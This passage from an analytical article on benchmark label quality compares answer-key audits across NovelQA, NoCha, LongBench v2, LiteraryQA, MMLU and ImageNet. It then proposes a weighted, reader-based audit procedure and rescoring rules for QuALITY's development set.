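| NovelQA | Four options, or a written answer | About 96 of 100 answers | No separate figure for wrong answers |
| NoCha | Paired true and false claims, not multiple-choice | 148 of 152 labels | Readers disputed 4 labels (2.6%) |
| LongBench v2 | Four options | Not reported | 2 of 70 questions, across all subjects |
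| LiteraryQA | Written answers, not multiple-choice | Kappa of 0.71 or 0.83 | About 15% to 20% of the original questions, including minor faults |

Individual readers agreed with the official answers more often in NovelQA and NoCha than in QuALITY, where validators chose the gold label 91.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that NovelQA and NoCha have better labels, because NovelQA's readers were already familiar with the books, and someone guessing between true and false in NoCha would be right half the time. Karpinska and colleagues also tried to resolve subjective claims in NoCha, while Pang and colleagues encouraged questions about feelings and motives in QuALITY. A dataset that asks mostly about facts can achieve high agreement, but it tests less of what people do when they read fiction.

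### How correction changed the scores

Of these four projects, only LiteraryQA compares scores before and after correction. Bonomo and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same 138 books. After correction, the share of Claude's answers that exactly matched an official answer rose from 1.2% to 4.3%, while Gemini's fell from 2.5% to 1.6%. Claude's F1 score, which measures shared words and has a maximum of 100, rose from 24.8 to 28.2, while Gemini's fell from 26.1 to 25.8.

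Claude wrote the corrections, so some of its improvement may have come from the official answers being closer to its own wording. On METEOR, a measure that also gives credit for synonyms, both models gained about one point. The corrections probably removed some real faults, but the improved score of a model that edited the answer key should not be the main evidence that the new key is better.

Written answers also need a grader, which can make mistakes. Bonomo and colleagues ranked seven models using scores that two of the researchers gave their answers, then compared that ranking with those from automatic measures. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, F1 reached only 0.06 and METEOR 0.44. The best language-model grader reached 0.69 when it could also read the summary. The confidence intervals are wide because there were only seven models. Multiple-choice questions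 don't need this kind of grader, which is one reason to repair QuALITY's answer key instead of replacing its options with written answers.

### QuALITY's unchanged answer key

There appears to be no published audit of QuALITY's own labels. Pang and colleagues released two minor updates in June 2022, but these only changed how a script removed web formatting from the stories. The script had sometimes joined two words in the original plain-text files, as in "Belgianpolitics". The questions and official answers are the same as in the original paper's version. Users may have reported mistakes that never led to an update.

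Audits of other benchmarks have also found many errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of MMLU's exam questions contain errors, including unclear wording. A 2026 relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs implies that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Neither rate can be applied to stories, but both benchmarks were widely used for years before anyone measured how many of their labels were faulty.

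### Why checking only failures overstates the error rate

An auditor could save time by checking only the questions that strong models get wrong. Bad labels are more common among these questions, as they probably are in QuALITY-HARD, so checking them is a good way to find bad labels but would overestimate how common they are in the whole dataset.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, treating the 2026 relabelling as correct. The last column of the table comes from applying Bayes' rule to Guo's figures, as was done earlier for QuALITY-HARD.

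| Which images the auditor checks | Share of all images | Share of these with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 model gets wrong | About 25% | 28% | About 63% |
| Those that four models all get wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% | About 40% |
| Those that 66 models all get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | About 21% |

An auditor who checked only the images where all 66 models disagree with the label, and assumed the rest were similar, would overstate the label error rate more than fivefold. They would also miss about four fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one model agreed with each of them.

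Guo found a similar pattern for disputed answers in VQA v2, a dataset of questions about pictures. Ten people answered each question, and Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of the questions that all six models failed. A disputed answer is closer to a contestable answer than to a gold-label error, so both kinds of label noise may be more common among the questions that models fail.

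Human review can prevent this. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a model had misclassified, but people selected only the clear ones. In Guo's audit, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. QuALITY's vote on ambiguity may similarly have kept some doubtful questions out of QuALITY-HARD.

### Correcting for checkers' mistakes

The people who check labels also make mistakes. Guo had one volunteer check the labels of 200 images from ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark built from models' failures, without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and judged 41% of those labels wrong. But on a separate set of images with known answers, the volunteer had caught only 10 of 14 wrong labels, while never rejecting a correct one. If the volunteer caught the same proportion of errors in ImageNet-Hard, the true error rate would be 41% divided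 by 10/14, or 57%. Because the test included only 14 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 40% to 90%.

Readers of a long story will also reject some correct answers, for example because they forgot a scene. The correction then needs a second term:

true error rate = (rejection rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Pang and colleagues' new readers rejected 6.5% of the gold labels, but some of those labels may be sound, and the readers may have accepted some faulty ones. If they reject 3% of sound labels and 80% of faulty ones, the share of labels that are faulty is (6.5% − 3%) / (80% − 3%), or about 4.5%. If they still reject 3% of sound labels but only half of the faulty ones, it is about 7.4%. To estimate the share of faulty labels, an auditor therefore has to measure how often the checkers reject sound and faulty labels, using questions with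 known answers.

Questions used to test the checkers should contain mistakes that people really made, like the one about the Red and Green Doctors in Nourse's story. Randomly changing some official answers would make the checkers seem better than they are, because a reader who hasn't seen the answer key will easily disagree with an absurd option.

### Errors that models do not reveal

Checking only models' failures can also make a dataset look cleaner than it is. If the auditor divides the errors found by the total number of questions, any wrong label that the models match counts as correct. With the 66 classifiers, this would have put ImageNet's error rate at about 2.3% instead of 11.1%.

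A model may match a wrong label because it misreads the item in the same way as the person who labelled it. Guo asked two recent vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, and counted an error only when both reported it. This method found one of about 14 errors that a human volunteer had found in the same images. A story could produce the same problem if its opening suggests one explanation and a single sentence near the end overturns it.

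Alternatively, the model may have memorized the official answer. Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on MMLU's faulty questions, but did equally well or better on the faulty ones in formal logic and professional law. They suggest that the models may have seen the questions and official answers in training. The same could happen with QuALITY, whose official answers are public, so a newer model that has memorized more of them might be worse at finding errors.

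Using more models helps only if the auditor checks every question where at least one model disagrees with the official answer. If the auditor checks only the questions where every model disagrees, adding models makes the search miss more errors, because a single model can match a wrong official answer through memorization or a lucky guess. The auditor also needs to check some of the questions where every model chose the official answer.

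### A workable audit of QuALITY

The development set is the best place to start an audit, because its 2,086 questions usually have votes from five validators and the votes are public.

1. Rank the questions by their votes. Those on which two validators chose the same rival to the gold label should come first, followed by those on which the validators overruled the writer or someone reported an ambiguity. If validators were independently wrong 9% of the time, about 7% of questions, or roughly 140, would have at least two dissenters.

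2. Give the full stories to several strong language models from different developers, and have them answer each question with the options in different orders. Add any question on which at least two models consistently prefer the same rival to the gold label.

3. Draw a random sample from the remaining questions, including ones that every validator and model answered correctly.

4. Have at least three new readers read each story and answer its selected questions. They should not know the official answers, the earlier votes or why a question was selected. For each question, they choose an option and quote the best evidence for it, then quote the best evidence for its strongest rival. They can also answer that two options are equally good or that none is true.

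5. Show the readers one another's quotations, still without revealing the official answer, and let them change their minds. If they all reject the gold label for the same option, it is a gold-label error. If they remain divided, or agree that two options are defensible, the official answer is contestable. If the dissenters withdraw their objections, the label stands. Questions with no true option should have a category of their own.

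6. Publish the decisions and quotations, and report scores on all questions as well as on the undisputed ones.

Asking for opposing evidence matters because QuALITY's validators could stop once they had found a plausible answer. Letting readers revise their answers should also remove some simple mistakes, as it did when Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators reconsidered their explanations. Some readers might give in to a confident majority when they revise, so the auditor should publish the readers' first answers too.

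The work is manageable. The development set has 115 stories, and QuALITY's validators took 50 to 60 minutes to read a story and answer its twenty questions. At that pace, three readers would need about 290 to 345 hours in total, plus time to find quotations. Most of that time would be spent reading, and checking 300 suspicious questions spread over 115 stories would mean reading almost every story anyway, so including a random sample would add little time.

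### Estimating the overall error rate

The auditor has to weight each group by its size to combine the results. Suppose the auditor uses votes and models to flag 300 suspicious questions, and readers find that 60 of them are faulty. Readers also check 200 of the other 1,786 questions and find that 4 are faulty. At that 2% rate, about 36 of the 1,786 would be faulty, so the estimate for the whole development set is 96 out of 2,086, or 4.6%.

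Using only the suspicious questions would give a rate of 20%. Pooling all 500 checked questions without weights would give 12.8%, while assuming that the unchecked questions were perfect would give at most 3.1%. Weighting also changed the estimate for MMLU, where Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9%. Their estimate for the whole benchmark fell to 6.49% after they weighted the subjects by size.

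Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the random sample. Four faults in 200 questions are consistent with a rate from about 0.5% to 5%, so the overall rate could be from about 3% to 7%. A larger random sample would narrow this range more than rechecking the suspicious questions would. The auditor would then use the test questions with known answers to correct for faults that the readers missed or imagined.

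### Scoring after an audit

An auditor who corrects the labels has to rescore the model's successes as well as its failures. When Guo added correct labels to ImageNet-Hard but still accepted the original ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only correct labels, on a slightly smaller set of images, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, which had matched wrong labels.

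For QuALITY, this means replacing the official answer when it is wrong and accepting either option when two are equally defensible. A judge who chose the old, incorrect answer should lose credit. But many debate experiments show the judge only two options, and the corrected answer may not be one of them. When it isn't, the question has to be dropped for every protocol, whether or not the judge matched the official answer.

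The undisputed questions will probably be easier on average, because readers are more likely to disagree about hard ones. Scores on them would therefore rise even if none of the removed labels had been wrong. Publishing both scores shows how much the comparison between protocols depends on the disputed questions. A test can also stay hard after disputed items are removed. Guo took the ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that two separate relabellings had confirmed as showing the labelled object and nothing else. The accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% to 44%, so they still got more than half of the remaining images wrong.
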